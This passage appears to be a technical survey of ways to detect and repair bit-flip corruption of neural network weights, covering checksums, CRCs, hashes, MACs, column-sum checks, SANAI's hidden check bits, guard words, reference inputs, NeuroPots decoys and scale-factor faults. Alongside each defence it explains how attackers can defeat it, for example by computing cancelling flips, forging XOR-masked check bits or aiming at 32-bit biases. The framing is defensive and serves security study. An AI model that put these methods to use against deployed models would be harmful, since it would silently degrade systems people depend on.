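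The objection is correct about the design, but Tol and colleagues did not test it, and avoiding detection would be harder than they suggest. If an attacker flipped ten bits in position 5, each in a different group, all ten would go undetected only about 6% of the time. In position 4, all ten would go undetected about 26% of the time, but each flip would change its weight by only 16.

The 40% estimate also looks too high because it scales time in proportion to the number of protected bits. RADAR already adds up complete 8-bit weights and then discards most of the sum. Keeping nine bits of each sum instead of two would catch any single-bit flip with hardly any extra arithmetic. The main drawback is storage, which for ResNet-20 would rise from 8.2 KB to about 37 KB, roughly a seventh of the network's size.

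### Cyclic redundancy checks, hashes and authentication codes

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed binary number using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder. With the divisor 1011 and the usual three zeros appended to the data, the weight 3 leaves the remainder 101 and −125 leaves 110. Unlike a sum, a CRC depends on the position of every bit. A well-chosen CRC always catches one or two bit flips in a block up to a certain length. According to Li, Rakin and colleagues, this guarantee takes 7 check bits for a group of 8 weights and 13 for a group of 512. A 13-bit CRC misses about one in 8,192 larger random errors.

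For ResNet-18, the 13-bit CRC took about five times as long to compute as RADAR's checksum and needed 36.4 KB of storage instead of 5.6 KB. It also offers little security. The change in the remainder depends only on which bits flip, so an attacker can work out in advance a combination that leaves the remainder unchanged. With the divisor 1011, flipping three bits that line up with the divisor's 1s always has this effect. For example, changing 00000011 to 10110011 turns a weight of 3 into −77, but the CRC stays at 101.

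A hash mixes the data more thoroughly. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, used the Pearson hash, which is simple enough for an 8-bit processor. It needs a table containing the numbers 0 to 255 in random order and works as follows:

1. Start with h = 0.
2. Combine h with the next weight by exclusive or (XOR), which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ.
3. Look up the result in the table and make the entry the new h.
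4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining weights and keep the final h as the hash.

If only one weight changes, its step looks up a different position in the table. No two table entries are equal, so h changes too, and it stays different through every later step. The hash therefore always detects a change to a single weight, however many of its bits flipped. If a second weight also changes, only one of its 256 possible values would restore the correct h, so the chance of an accidental match is about 0.4%, compared with 100% for the pair of flips that the plain sum missed.

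Javaheripi and Koushanfar store one 8-bit hash for each protected layer. To save time, they protect only the layers an attack is most likely to target, in some cases just one. They report detecting every attack they tried, without false alarms, while using under 1.3 KB of storage and adding less than 1% to the running time on an embedded graphics processor. But they assume the attacker knows which layers they protect. Such an attacker could target the other layers, although that would probably take more bit flips.

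The Pearson hash is too short and simple to withstand an attacker who knows its table and the order of the weights. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 has no known shortcut for finding other data with the same digest (the hash's output). However, it uses no key, so an attacker who can overwrite the stored digest can replace it with one computed from the altered weights.

A message authentication code (MAC) closes this gap because its result depends on a secret key. Without the key, an attacker who changes the weights cannot compute the matching code and must guess it, with one chance in 2⁶⁴ of being right for a 64-bit code. The attacker can still restore an older version of the weights together with its valid code. To prevent this, the device must also keep a version number that the attacker cannot lower.

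| Check | Random flips | Attacker can change the weights only | Attacker can also change the stored checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Catches any single flip; some pairs cancel | Can choose flips that cancel | Can recompute the sum |
| CRC | Certain to catch a few flips; misses others rarely | Can calculate flips that leave it unchanged | Can recompute the CRC |
| Cryptographic hash | Misses almost nothing | No practical way around it | Can recompute the hash |
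| MAC | Misses almost nothing | No practical way around it without the key | No practical way around it without the key |

For accidental errors, a CRC can work better than a stronger algorithm such as a hash. A 13-bit hash would miss about one pair of bit flips in 8,192, while a suitable 13-bit CRC would miss none. Philip Koopman, who announced the FAA's *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (2015) on his blog in *faa crc report* (2015), considers a hash "probably not the best" choice for detecting faults.

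### Where the reference and the key must be

An unkeyed check needs a reference value that the attacker cannot overwrite. RADAR and HASHTAG keep theirs in SRAM on the processor chip, away from the DRAM that Rowhammer can corrupt. HASHTAG argues that a few kilobytes of hashes would be hard to hit with Rowhammer even in DRAM.

On a microcontroller, on-chip SRAM protects the reference less well, because the weights are often on the same chip and electromagnetic pulses can change SRAM, as Breier and colleagues showed with their memory chip. The device must also reload the reference into SRAM at each start. If it computes a new one from the weights in flash, it will accept any error already in them. The developer should compute the reference from the original model and store it in memory that the device cannot rewrite in normal use.

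A MAC can be stored next to the weights, but its key must be kept where the attacker can neither read nor replace it. Ordinary flash is unsuitable if the attacker can read it. In *Towards the Integration of Reliability and Security Mechanisms*, Deligiannis, Cantoro and colleagues (2021) put the key inside the decryption circuit between the memory and the processor, if possible as part of the circuit's wiring.

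Detecting accidental corruption doesn't require secrecy, and a damaged reference usually causes a false alarm at worst. Storing the reference in a separate memory from the weights still helps, because one event is then less likely to damage both. A glitch during the final comparison could still defeat any of these checks, as it could the vote.

### Encryption and hidden parity

Encrypting the weights does not necessarily reveal that someone has changed them. In counter mode, a common form of encryption, the device XORs the weights with a secret stream of bits, so flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. An attacker who cannot read the weights can still change an 8-bit weight from 3 to −125 by flipping its sign bit.

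Other encryption modes spread the damage. In one that Deligiannis and colleagues studied, a single flipped bit scrambles its 128-bit block and all the blocks after it. The program could detect nearly all random errors by checking a known pattern at the end of the data. They tested only natural faults, and for deliberate ones they recommend authenticated encryption, which includes a MAC.

In 2023, Maji, Lee and colleagues built a chip that combines encryption with parity (*An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*). A parity bit records whether the number of ones is odd or even, so any even number of flips goes undetected. A 64-bit cryptographic checksum for every 64 weights would be much stronger but would take up 12.5% more memory. A single checksum for the whole model would take up almost no extra memory, but after an error the chip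 would have to fetch the entire model again.

Their chip avoids the extra memory by replacing the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit for that weight and then encrypting the result. Each encrypted row holds the same bit position from 64 different weights. Changing one bit of an encrypted row scrambles the whole row when decrypted, so each of the 64 weights has about an even chance of failing its parity check. The chance that all 64 pass is about 1 in 2⁶⁴.

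The team fired electromagnetic pulses at the chip and reported that the chip detected all 100,000 faults in the stored model. The protection increased area by 5.9% and energy per multiplication by 37%. The cipher also acts as a sensor, because a pulse that disturbs the network's calculations is likely to disturb the cipher too.

### A checksum carried through the multiplication

A program can also check a layer's weights when it multiplies an input by them. For a weight matrix W, the sum of the outputs equals the dot product of W's column sums and the input. The program saves the column sums of the clean matrix, which are (4, 2) for [[3, −2], [1, 4]]. For x = (5, 7), the outputs should therefore add up to 4·5 + 2·7 = 34, and the correct outputs, 1 and 33, do. If the 3 changes to −125, the outputs are −639 and 33, which add up to −606. This doesn't match the 34 computed from the saved column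 sums, so the program detects the error.

The check works only if the column sums are computed from the clean matrix. The corrupted matrix has column sums (−124, 2), which give −124·5 + 2·7 = −606. This equals the sum of the wrong outputs, so the check misses the error.

Some published checks have this limitation because they were designed to find errors in the calculation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of large language models, describes a check that adds up several inputs and multiplies the total by the weights in memory. Suppose the inputs are (5, 7) and (1, 1). The corrupted layer's first outputs are −639 and −127, which add up to −766. Multiplying the combined input (6, 8) by the same corrupted row gives −750 − 16 = −766. The two results agree because both calculations use the wrong weight.

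Saved column sums also detect the pair of flips that the plain sum missed. With −125 and 126 in the first row, the outputs are 257 and 33, which total 290 instead of 34. The errors would cancel only if the two inputs were equal. But flips within one column can cancel for every input. If the −2 becomes 126 and the 4 becomes −124, the second column still adds up to 2. The outputs are then 897 and −863, which are both wrong but still total 34.

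A second set of sums can fix this and also show where an error is. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes the usual method, which multiplies each term by its position before adding. Counting the first row once and the second row twice gives column sums of (5, 6), which predict a weighted total of 5·5 + 6·7 = 67. With the pair of errors in the second column, the weighted total is instead 897 − 2·863 = −829, so the check detects them.

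For the original error, the weighted total is −639 + 2·33 = −573. Both totals are too low by 640. An error in the second output would throw the weighted total off by twice as much as the plain one, so the first output must be wrong. Adding 640 to −639 gives the correct value, 1. This repairs the output for this input, but the wrong weight stays in memory.

### Column sums on a microcontroller

In 2023, Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues adapted this check to microcontrollers in *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*. For fully connected layers, they compute the column sums before deployment and store them with the weights. The check then adds only 320 multiplications to the 16,384 in a layer with 256 inputs and 64 outputs. If each sum takes 16 bits, the sums for that layer occupy 512 bytes, about 3% of the space its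 weights take up.

They also multiply the rows by chosen numbers before adding them. If a column contained 3 and −3, an error in that column's input would change the two outputs by opposite amounts, so a plain sum would miss it. Doubling the second row makes the column sum to −3 instead of 0, so the check can detect the error.

The researchers simulated 200,000 runs of an anomaly detector made of fully connected layers and flipped one register bit in each. Without protection, 35.37% of the flips produced a wrong output with no warning. Column sums, together with duplicated scaling and rounding steps, reduced this to 0.0013% in the layers they protected and added 10.49% to the running time. The earlier method, which in effect repeats the whole multiplication, added 135.8%. For three convolutional networks, the complete protection added 14% to 25%.

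These tests covered only faults in registers, not in stored weights. The method for fully connected layers should also detect most corrupted weights, because its sums come from the clean model. When the input to a corrupted weight is 0, the check misses the fault, but the output is still correct. The check for depth-wise convolutions, which are common in small networks, would not detect corrupted weights. It multiplies the summed inputs by the filter in memory, so a corrupted filter changes both sides of the comparison equally.

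Like the randomized checks, this comparison is exact for integer sums before scaling but needs a tolerance in floating point. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the size of the rounding differences for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large networks. He set a threshold that should cause one false alarm in a million matrix multiplications, then flipped bits in the results. The check detected 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent but none of 600 flips in the lowest fraction bits. Khosla changed only the outputs, and his check recomputed its sums from the matrices in memory, so it would not have detected a corrupted weight.

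### What a code can detect or correct

An error-correcting code adds check bits to the data so that only some combinations of bits, called codewords, are valid. The code's *minimum distance*, d, is the smallest number of bits in which any two codewords differ.

At least d bits must flip to turn one codeword into another. Fewer flips leave an invalid combination, so the code can detect up to d − 1 errors. A decoder corrects errors by choosing the nearest codeword, which is guaranteed to be the right one only if fewer than d/2 bits have flipped.

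Repeating a bit five times gives the codewords 00000 and 11111, with d = 5. If the correct word is 00000 and two bits flip, the result might be 11000. The nearest codeword is 00000, so the decoder restores it. If three bits flip to give 11100, the nearest codeword is 11111, and the decoder makes the error worse without any warning. A program that only detected errors would have flagged three or four flips, but not five.

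A code with distance 5 can correct any two errors or detect any four, but not both at once. A single parity bit gives distance 2, which is enough to detect one error but not to correct it. The 13-bit CRC for RADAR's larger groups has distance 3, so it detects any two bit flips.

### SANAI: check bits hidden in the weights

A conventional code needs extra memory for its check bits. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, published in November, store the check bits inside the weights instead, so the model file stays the same size. The software version works in five steps:

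1. Flip 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measure how much accuracy the network loses.
2. Select the most fragile layers and take the top three to five bits of each of their weights.
3. Calculate check bits for these top bits. The stronger of the two codes adds 88 check bits to every 48 data bits and can correct up to 12 errors.
4. Hide the check bits in the low bits of weights in less fragile layers, using a pattern that depends on a secret key.
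5. When reading the model, use the key to recover the check bits and correct the top bits.

The space in the other layers limits how much of the network the method can protect. Protecting the top three bits of a weight takes 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 check bits, and in most experiments each weight in the other layers had room for five. The method can therefore protect at most 5/(5 + 5.5), or 48%, of the weights without using space in the fragile layers. If it protects the top four bits, the limit is 41%.

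The key also determines which weights share a codeword, which matters because attacks tend to concentrate on a few sensitive places. In one test, an attacker flipped 500 bits in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. When each codeword covered neighbouring weights, 22 codewords had more errors than the lighter code could correct, and accuracy fell to 10.1%. When a secret ordering spread the same flips across codewords, none had more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

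The next table shows accuracy when random errors occur in the protected layers. At a 12% error rate, about one bit in eight is wrong.

| Network and dataset | No errors | 6% of bits wrong | 12% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |

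An unprotected ResNet-18 was already at chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8% of its bits wrong, so the improvement is very large. But the summary of the results, that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of its original value at error rates up to 12%, does not hold for all of these networks. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, fell from 77.9% to 51.9% accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at an error rate of 6%. In that run, some of the check bits were in the damaged layers.

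Most of the results for image classifiers also assume that the layers holding the check bits are free of errors. When Rahaman and colleagues damaged those layers too, ResNet-18 still reached 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 12% of bits wrong. Real damage may be less evenly spread than these random flips, since a pulse can change several bits of one byte at once, as happened in the memory-chip tests.

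The method repairs only the layers it covers. Ten chosen flips in one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct cut its MMLU score from 71.0% to 27.0%. Protecting 20% of the weights did not help because the selection left out that layer. Protecting 30% included the layer and restored the score to 71.0%.

Compact networks, the kind most likely to run on small devices, were harder to protect against attack. After 500 bit flips and correction with the stronger code, MobileNet-V2 had only 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and EfficientNet-B0 had 10.3%.

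### SANAI's two hardware checkers

Rahaman and colleagues also designed two small circuits that check weights on their way from memory to an accelerator, and tested the circuits in simulation on a network with 140,384 weights. The circuits use different codes from the software version, and they raise an alarm but do not correct errors.

Design A encodes 16 weights at a time. The top seven bits of each weight make up 112 data bits, and 14 check bits replace the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. The code has a minimum distance of 5, so it detects any combination of up to four bit errors in these 126 bits. The lowest bits of the other two weights are outside the code, but a flip there changes a weight by only 1.

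Design B calculates one number, P, from the 16 weights in a block, much as RADAR does. It adds or subtracts each weight according to a secret pattern. The circuit then calculates ⌊(P + 32)/64⌋ and records only its parity. The designers adjust the weights slightly in advance so that each block gives the parity they want, and a code across many blocks checks these parities.

They injected 8,774 faults at each bit position, with these detection rates:

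| Flipped bit | Change in the weight | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (sign) | 128 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.4% |

Design B misses every flip of the sign bit because the flip changes P by 128, which is two steps of 64 and leaves the parity of the result unchanged. If P is 70, the circuit calculates ⌊102/64⌋ = 1, which is odd. If a 3 in the block becomes −125, P falls to −58 and the result is ⌊−26/64⌋ = −1, which is also odd. Flipping bit 6 instead turns the 3 into 67 and raises P to 134. The result is then 2, which is even, so the circuit detects the change.

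This blind spot is serious because more than 90% of the flips in RADAR's analysis were in the sign bit. Steps of 128 would remove the blind spot, but they would halve the detection rate for bits 5 and 6 and require larger adjustments to the weights. Rahaman and colleagues therefore recommend Design A.

Design A adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, and it causes no delays. A conventional checker with the same code would need 10.94% more memory for its check bits. The researchers also tried a version that corrects up to two errors in each block. When a block had three errors, this version silently changed the weights to a wrong codeword 47% of the time. It would also have needed a buffer as large as all the weights together, so the researchers left correction to software.

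The circuit XORs each check bit with one bit of a secret sequence, which is meant to prevent an attacker from forging the check bits. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could predict the sequence after seeing about 40 of its bits, and they suggest a stronger generator.

A stronger generator would not be enough, because an attacker doesn't need to know the sequence. Suppose a data bit and its check bit are both 1, and the check bit is stored as 0 after being XORed with a secret bit of 1. The attacker flips both stored bits, so the data bit becomes 0 and the stored check bit becomes 1. The circuit XORs the stored check bit with the secret bit, gets 0, which matches the altered data bit, and accepts the pair. Encryption in counter mode has the same weakness.

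To fool Design A in this way, an attacker must flip at least five particular bits in one block. That is very difficult with Rowhammer, because Tol and colleagues found they could realistically flip only about one chosen bit per 4 KB page of memory. But Rahaman and colleagues also want to protect against malicious software that can write to the weights, which could easily change all five bits. Stopping such software would require a MAC whose key the software can't access.

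## Canaries: guard words, decoy neurons and reference inputs

A checksum over all the weights has to read every one of them. A canary is a cheaper test that looks at a few places or at one example. Programs can use three kinds:

- A guard word is a fixed value that the program stores among its data and reads back later.
- A decoy neuron has weights that an attacker is likely to choose, so the program checks those and skips the rest.
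- A reference input is a stored example that the network classifies from time to time. The program compares the result with the one an intact network gave.

### Guard words

Suppose a network's data fills 65,536 words of memory and every 1,024th word is a guard word. With 32-bit words, the 64 guard words take up 256 bytes out of 256 KB. If one random word changes, it has a 64/65,536 chance, or about 0.1%, of being a guard word, so the check misses about 99.9% of such errors.

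Guard words are much better at detecting continuous damage than scattered damage. Any run of 1,024 damaged words includes a guard word, and a run of 100 includes one about 10% of the time. If the damage is scattered, about 710 random words must change before the chance of detection reaches 50%. Programmers therefore use guard words mainly against buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A guard word directly after the buffer catches an overflow of even one word.

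A strong electromagnetic pulse could also change a guard word. In memory-chip tests by Breier and colleagues, a pulse changed at least 6% of the bits on average. If such damage were spread evenly, a single 32-bit guard word would change 86% of the time. The pulses often turned bytes into 11111111, which a guard word made entirely of ones would not reveal. A guard word that mixes ones and zeros can reveal changes from zero to one and from one to zero.

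Rowhammer does more scattered damage. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, searched 64 MB of a server's memory and found 20,088 bits that they could flip, or about 37 in a million. At that density, 256 KB would contain about 78 vulnerable bits, but there would be only about a 7% chance of finding any in the guard words. About half of the vulnerable bits flipped from 0 to 1 and the other half from 1 to 0, so a vulnerable bit in a guard word would also have to hold the value that can flip. Even an attacker who hammered the whole region would probably leave all 64 guard words unchanged, and one who chose individual bits could avoid them.

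### Comparing every output score

A network with fixed weights should always return the same scores for the same input. Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used this to build a detector in *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (2021). The detector stores one reference image and the 1,000 scores that the intact network gives it. It later runs the image through the network again and raises an alarm if any score differs.

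They tested the detector on three image classifiers by changing random bits or bytes in the weights and biases. Each test used one of 1,000 photographs and one, five or ten faults, which stayed in place during the check. The last column of the table shows how often the faults made the network's first choice wrong.

| Network | Faults | Some score changed | First choice became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
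| AlexNet | 1 | 66.0% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | 10 | 100% | 13.8% |
| VGG | 1 | 64.3% | 2.1% |
| VGG | 10 | 99.9% | 13.7% |
| GoogleNet | 1 | 83.5% | 3.4% |
| GoogleNet | 10 | 100% | 24.7% |

Comparing only the top label would have detected a few percent of the single faults, while comparing all the scores detected about two thirds or more. The detector raised no false alarms.

Köylü and colleagues also report that the detector caught every fault that made the top label wrong, except for one case in GoogleNet that they attribute to a numerical overflow. Such a high detection rate was almost certain, because they checked for wrong labels on the same image that served as the reference, and a fault cannot change the top label without changing at least one score. The result therefore doesn't show how often a fault could pass the check and still make the top label wrong for a different image.

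### Damage that affects only other inputs

The two-output layer from the earlier worked example can act as a classifier that picks the class with the higher score. Its weights are [[3, −2], [1, 4]], and a flipped bit turns the 3 into −125.

| Input | Correct scores | Scores after the flip | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) | (1, 33) | (−639, 33) | 2 both times |
| (0, 7) | (−14, 28) | (−14, 28) | 2 both times |
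| (5, 1) | (13, 9) | (−627, 9) | Changes from 1 to 2 |

With (5, 7) as the reference input, comparing scores detects the fault but comparing labels does not. With (0, 7), both comparisons miss it because the corrupted weight is multiplied by 0, so the classifier would pass every check and still misclassify (5, 1).

This happens in larger networks because ReLU sets many activations to 0, and Köylü and colleagues suggest this is why some faults left all 1,000 scores unchanged. Several reference inputs help if they activate different neurons. Rounding the scores to 8-bit numbers can also hide a small change, so a program should compare the last layer's unrounded sums where it can. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) puts faults that change the scores but not the classification in a separate category.

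The pulse experiments on the Neural Compute Stick 2 give some idea of how well the reference-image check proposed by Kučerák and colleagues would work if it compared only the top label. When major degradation left the scores looking normal, the damaged network still chose the healthy network's label for about 23% of images, so a check with one reference image would miss such damage at about that rate. A check with three images would miss it about 1% of the time if their results were independent.

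Minor damage is much harder to find this way. Some of the pulses left two labels in 512 wrong. A random reference image has a 0.4% chance of revealing damage that small, and a program would need about 590 images for a 90% chance of detecting it.

Kučerák and colleagues suggest comparing the scores or using more images, and write that either can improve detection while keeping the work per check constant. This is plausible for the scores, because the stick already returns all 1,000 of them. With more images, the work per check stays constant only if the program rotates through them across checks, which delays detection. Before relying on an exact comparison of scores, a developer should confirm that an intact stick returns identical scores every time.

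### The cost of a reference input

Köylü and colleagues ran their check after every inference, which doubled the running time. One check per 100 inferences would add about 1%. Their hardware version needed 4 KB of dedicated memory and less than 1% more logic. Since 1,000 32-bit scores fill 4 KB, the reference image was presumably in main memory. For a keyword spotter with a 49 × 10 array of 8-bit numbers as input and 12 possible answers, the reference input and its scores would take 502 bytes.

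Köylü and colleagues also proposed a detector that needs less computation and no reference input. It counts the active neurons in each layer during normal use and raises an alarm if the number is unusual. This added less than 2% to the running time, with false alarms on 1.6% to 3.8% of inputs at the best settings. They write that it detects at least 96% of faults that affect the result, but that figure counts missed faults as covered if they were harmless. With a single fault in AlexNet, the fault made the network's first choice wrong in 1.7% of trials. The detector missed these harmful faults in 0.8% of all trials, so it caught only about half of them. For ten faults in GoogleNet, the same calculation gives 94%.

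The program could check the reference image only when the neuron count is unusual. This would remove the false alarms, but the program would also miss any fault that doesn't produce an unusual neuron count.

Inside an accelerator, test inputs can be much smaller than an image. The method in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) sends four test vectors through an array of multipliers each time the array loads a new block of weights. The test takes four extra clock cycles and checks for circuits stuck at one value. It can't find all of them, because the loaded weights don't exercise every circuit, but a correct response means the array will very likely work properly with those weights.

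### NeuroPots: weights that attract an attack

An attacker who wants to ruin a network with few bit flips usually searches for them by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each weight affects the network's error. The search tries the bits with the largest gradients in each layer, keeps the flip that does the most harm, and repeats. The result depends on the attacker's sample images. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) ran the search on ResNet-20 with three different samples, and no layer received a flip in all three runs. A defender therefore cannot easily predict which weights to check.

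*NeuroPots* makes the attack more predictable by planting decoys, which Liu and colleagues call honey neurons. The simpler of their two methods multiplies a neuron's output by a factor γ and divides its outgoing weights by γ. If the output is o and a weight is w, the contribution to the next layer stays the same:

(w/γ) · (γo) = wo

But if a bit flip changes the stored weight by d, the contribution becomes

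(w/γ + d) · γo = wo + γdo

The flip now does γ times as much harm. Suppose o = 5, w = 8 and γ = 2. The contribution is 40 both before and after planting the decoy. Flipping the top bit of the original weight turns 8 into −120 and changes the contribution by −640. The decoy has a weight of 4 and an output of 10, so the same flip turns 4 into −124 and changes the contribution by −1,280. The gradient also doubles, so the search is more likely to choose the decoy's weight.

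Rounding makes the decoys slightly inaccurate. If a weight of 7 is halved to 3.5 and the program stores it as 4, its contribution rises from 35 to 40. In six networks, this method lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points. On a device that also stores activations as 8-bit numbers, the larger outputs might exceed the maximum, so developers would need to allow for that. The other method retrains the network to give the chosen neurons larger outputs.

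To check a decoy, the program sets the decoy's output to 1 and all the other inputs of the next layer to 0, then runs that layer. If the first input of the small classifier were a decoy, running the layer on (1, 0) would return that input's two weights, 3 and 1. After the bit flip, it would return −125 and 1. In a convolutional layer, the result is the sum of the weights in each small filter, so two flips in the same filter can cancel each other out.

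If a sum is wrong, the program replaces the filter with a clean copy from a protected part of the processor. For ResNet-34, the copies took up 99 KB, about 0.5% of the model's size. This does not repair flips outside the decoys, but Liu and colleagues found that repairing the most harmful flips was often enough. In one attack on VGG-16, 10 of the 13 flips hit decoys, and repairing them raised accuracy from about 11% to 90%.

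In tests, the check detected all 50 attacks of each type on each network and added 1.1% to 9.7% to the running time. In ResNet-20, it covered 2.8% of the neurons. Monitoring random neurons instead would require checking at least half of them to detect 90% of attacks, and an inference would take 2.6 times as long.

These results apply to attackers who search for harmful bits. A cosmic ray is no more likely to hit a decoy weight than any other, so if decoys hold 0.5% of the weights, they will reveal about one random flip in 200.

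### Attackers who know about the decoys

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who know that the network contains decoys but not where they are. One such attacker avoids the 2% of weights with the largest gradients, since decoys are likely to be among them. The next table compares this attacker with an ordinary one, when both can flip only one bit per memory page. A repair counts as successful if accuracy returns to within 3 percentage points of the original.

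| Network | Flips needed without decoys | Flips needed with decoys | Flips needed when avoiding likely decoys | Successful repairs, ordinary attack | Successful repairs, avoiding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16 | 5 | 17 | 90% | 76% |
| VGG-16 | 41 | 22 | 75 | 92% | 88% |
| AlexNet | 16 | 13 | 31 | 84% | 80% |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 86% | 64% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 78% | 76% |

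The defence still detected every attack. But the decoys made most of these networks easier to damage, so they are a liability if the check or repair fails. In MobileNet-V2, a compact network, the attacker who avoided likely decoys needed no more flips than before.

An attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are can avoid them completely, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They respond by turning more of the sensitive neurons into decoys and applying the scaling in reverse to others, so that flips there do less harm. In ResNet-20, this raised the number of flips needed from 14 to 243. Secrecy also mattered in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), which used decoys earlier to detect manipulated images. An attacker who knew the pattern that the detector looked for succeeded nearly 90% of the time, unless the detector sampled neurons at random. *HammerDodger* (2023) instead shuffles the network's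 channels to keep the targets moving, and also monitors the output scores.

An attacker can also avoid the decoys by targeting values other than weights. Networks with 8-bit weights usually keep their biases as 32-bit integers. Flipping bit 30 of a bias changes it by about a billion, whereas the product of an 8-bit weight and an 8-bit input is at most about 16,000. Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in such high-precision values, without calculating gradients or knowing the weights. In ResNet-18, one of these flips lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip in the 8-bit weights. They object that *NeuroPots* attracts only gradient-based searches. They did not test their attack against it, but the objection is sound, because the check reads the decoys' weights and not the biases. A reference input would probably reveal a large change in a bias,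 since the network adds its biases for every input.

Even when decoys detect an attack, they cannot show that a repair is complete. Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Crossfire*, tested *NeuroPots* on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecular structures. *NeuroPots* detected nearly all attacks, but after 15 bit flips by an attack designed for these networks, it restored every weight in only 5% of cases. Their own method, which adds hashes for each layer, row and column, restored every weight in 41%. The row and column hashes locate changed weights outside the decoys, and the layer hash shows whether the repair worked.

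Decoys may be more useful when combined with more robust networks. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) describes a training method that reduces the number of highly sensitive weights. Networks trained this way needed 60% to 80% fewer decoys for the same resistance to attack.

### Samples and complete checks

Canaries sample a network's memory or behaviour, whereas a full checksum reads every protected byte. The 64 guard words would miss a single changed weight 99.9% of the time, while a plain sum over all 65,536 words would always detect a single flipped bit.

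The checksum has to read 1,024 times as many words as the guard-word check, but it can spread those reads over many checks. A program could add 64 words to a running sum at each check, the same number the guard-word check reads, and compare the total after 1,024 checks. This would detect a lasting single-bit error by the end of the next complete pass, whereas a guard-word check that missed the error once would miss it every time.

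A reference input can detect errors that a checksum cannot. If the network used the wrong address from the earlier example, a checksum that read the weights from the right address would pass, but the network would return (−3, 62) instead of (1, 33) for the reference input (5, 7). A reference input is also more practical than a checksum on the Neural Compute Stick 2, where the host cannot read the weights back.

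## State outside the weights: scales, code and control registers

A wrong address, a wrong scale, a changed instruction or a bad processor setting can make a network fail even though every stored weight is correct. A checksum over the weights would not detect any of these faults.

Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, measured how much of a network's file is vulnerable to such faults. They compiled a small network that recognizes handwritten digits for the AMD-Xilinx DPU, a commercial accelerator. The compiled file was only 5.8 KB, so they could flip each of its roughly 46,000 bits, one at a time. After each flip, they ran the altered file on 10,000 test images using a real board, while a separate computer recorded the outcome and reset the board if it froze.

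About 64% of the flips had no effect, and 15% reduced the network's accuracy by less than a fifth of its normal 93.12%. The other 21% were critical: 4.5% of all flips caused a larger loss of accuracy, 8.7% stopped the program and 8.1% froze the board.

| Part of the file | Size in bytes | Critical bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.33% |
| Code for the three layers | 1,672 | 22% to 35%, depending on the layer |
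| Configuration | 1,024 | 13% |
| Names of layers and file regions | 1,344 | 8% and 26% in two tables |
| Symbol table | 432 | 16% |
| File footer | 764 | 39% |

The weights and biases contained only about 15 of the roughly 9,750 critical bits. The worst of these were high bits of the output layer's biases, and corrupting one of them cut accuracy to 46%.

These proportions would differ on many devices. Gongye and Fei changed the file before loading it, but a program may need the names and symbols only while it loads the model, so flipping a bit in them after loading might do nothing. In a large network, the weights make up nearly the whole file, so a random flip will usually hit one of them. An attacker who can choose the bit could still target the code.

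The effect of a flip also depends on the file format. Gongye and Fei repeated the test with the same network in TorchScript, a format for running PyTorch models on ordinary processors. 40% of the flips stopped the program, and only 0.1% left it running with a large loss of accuracy.

### A wrong scale factor

An 8-bit layer adds its products into a 32-bit sum, then divides the sum by a scale factor to bring it back to 8 bits. In an example from Gongye and Fei, the factor is 134, or 10000110 in unsigned binary. Flipping the top bit changes the factor to 6. The next table shows what this would do to four of a layer's sums.

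| Sum | Correct output (÷ 134) | Faulty result (÷ 6) | Output after clipping to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 3 | 67 | 67 |
| −670 | −5 | −112 | −112 |
| 1,340 | 10 | 223 | 127 |
| 2,680 | 20 | 447 | 127 |

A wrong scale factor shared by a fully connected layer changes all of the layer's outputs, while a wrong weight changes only one. If the wrong factor makes every result about 22 times too large, most of the larger results end up at the limit, and the next layer receives the same number for results that should have been 10 and 20.

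This flip reduced the digit network to random guessing. Gongye and Fei also simulated top-bit flips in the scale factors of two ImageNet classifiers, one layer at a time. More than half of the flips in ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy from 72.2% to random guessing, and 35% of those in ResNet-50 did the same from 77.3%. Flips in layers closer to the input generally did more harm.

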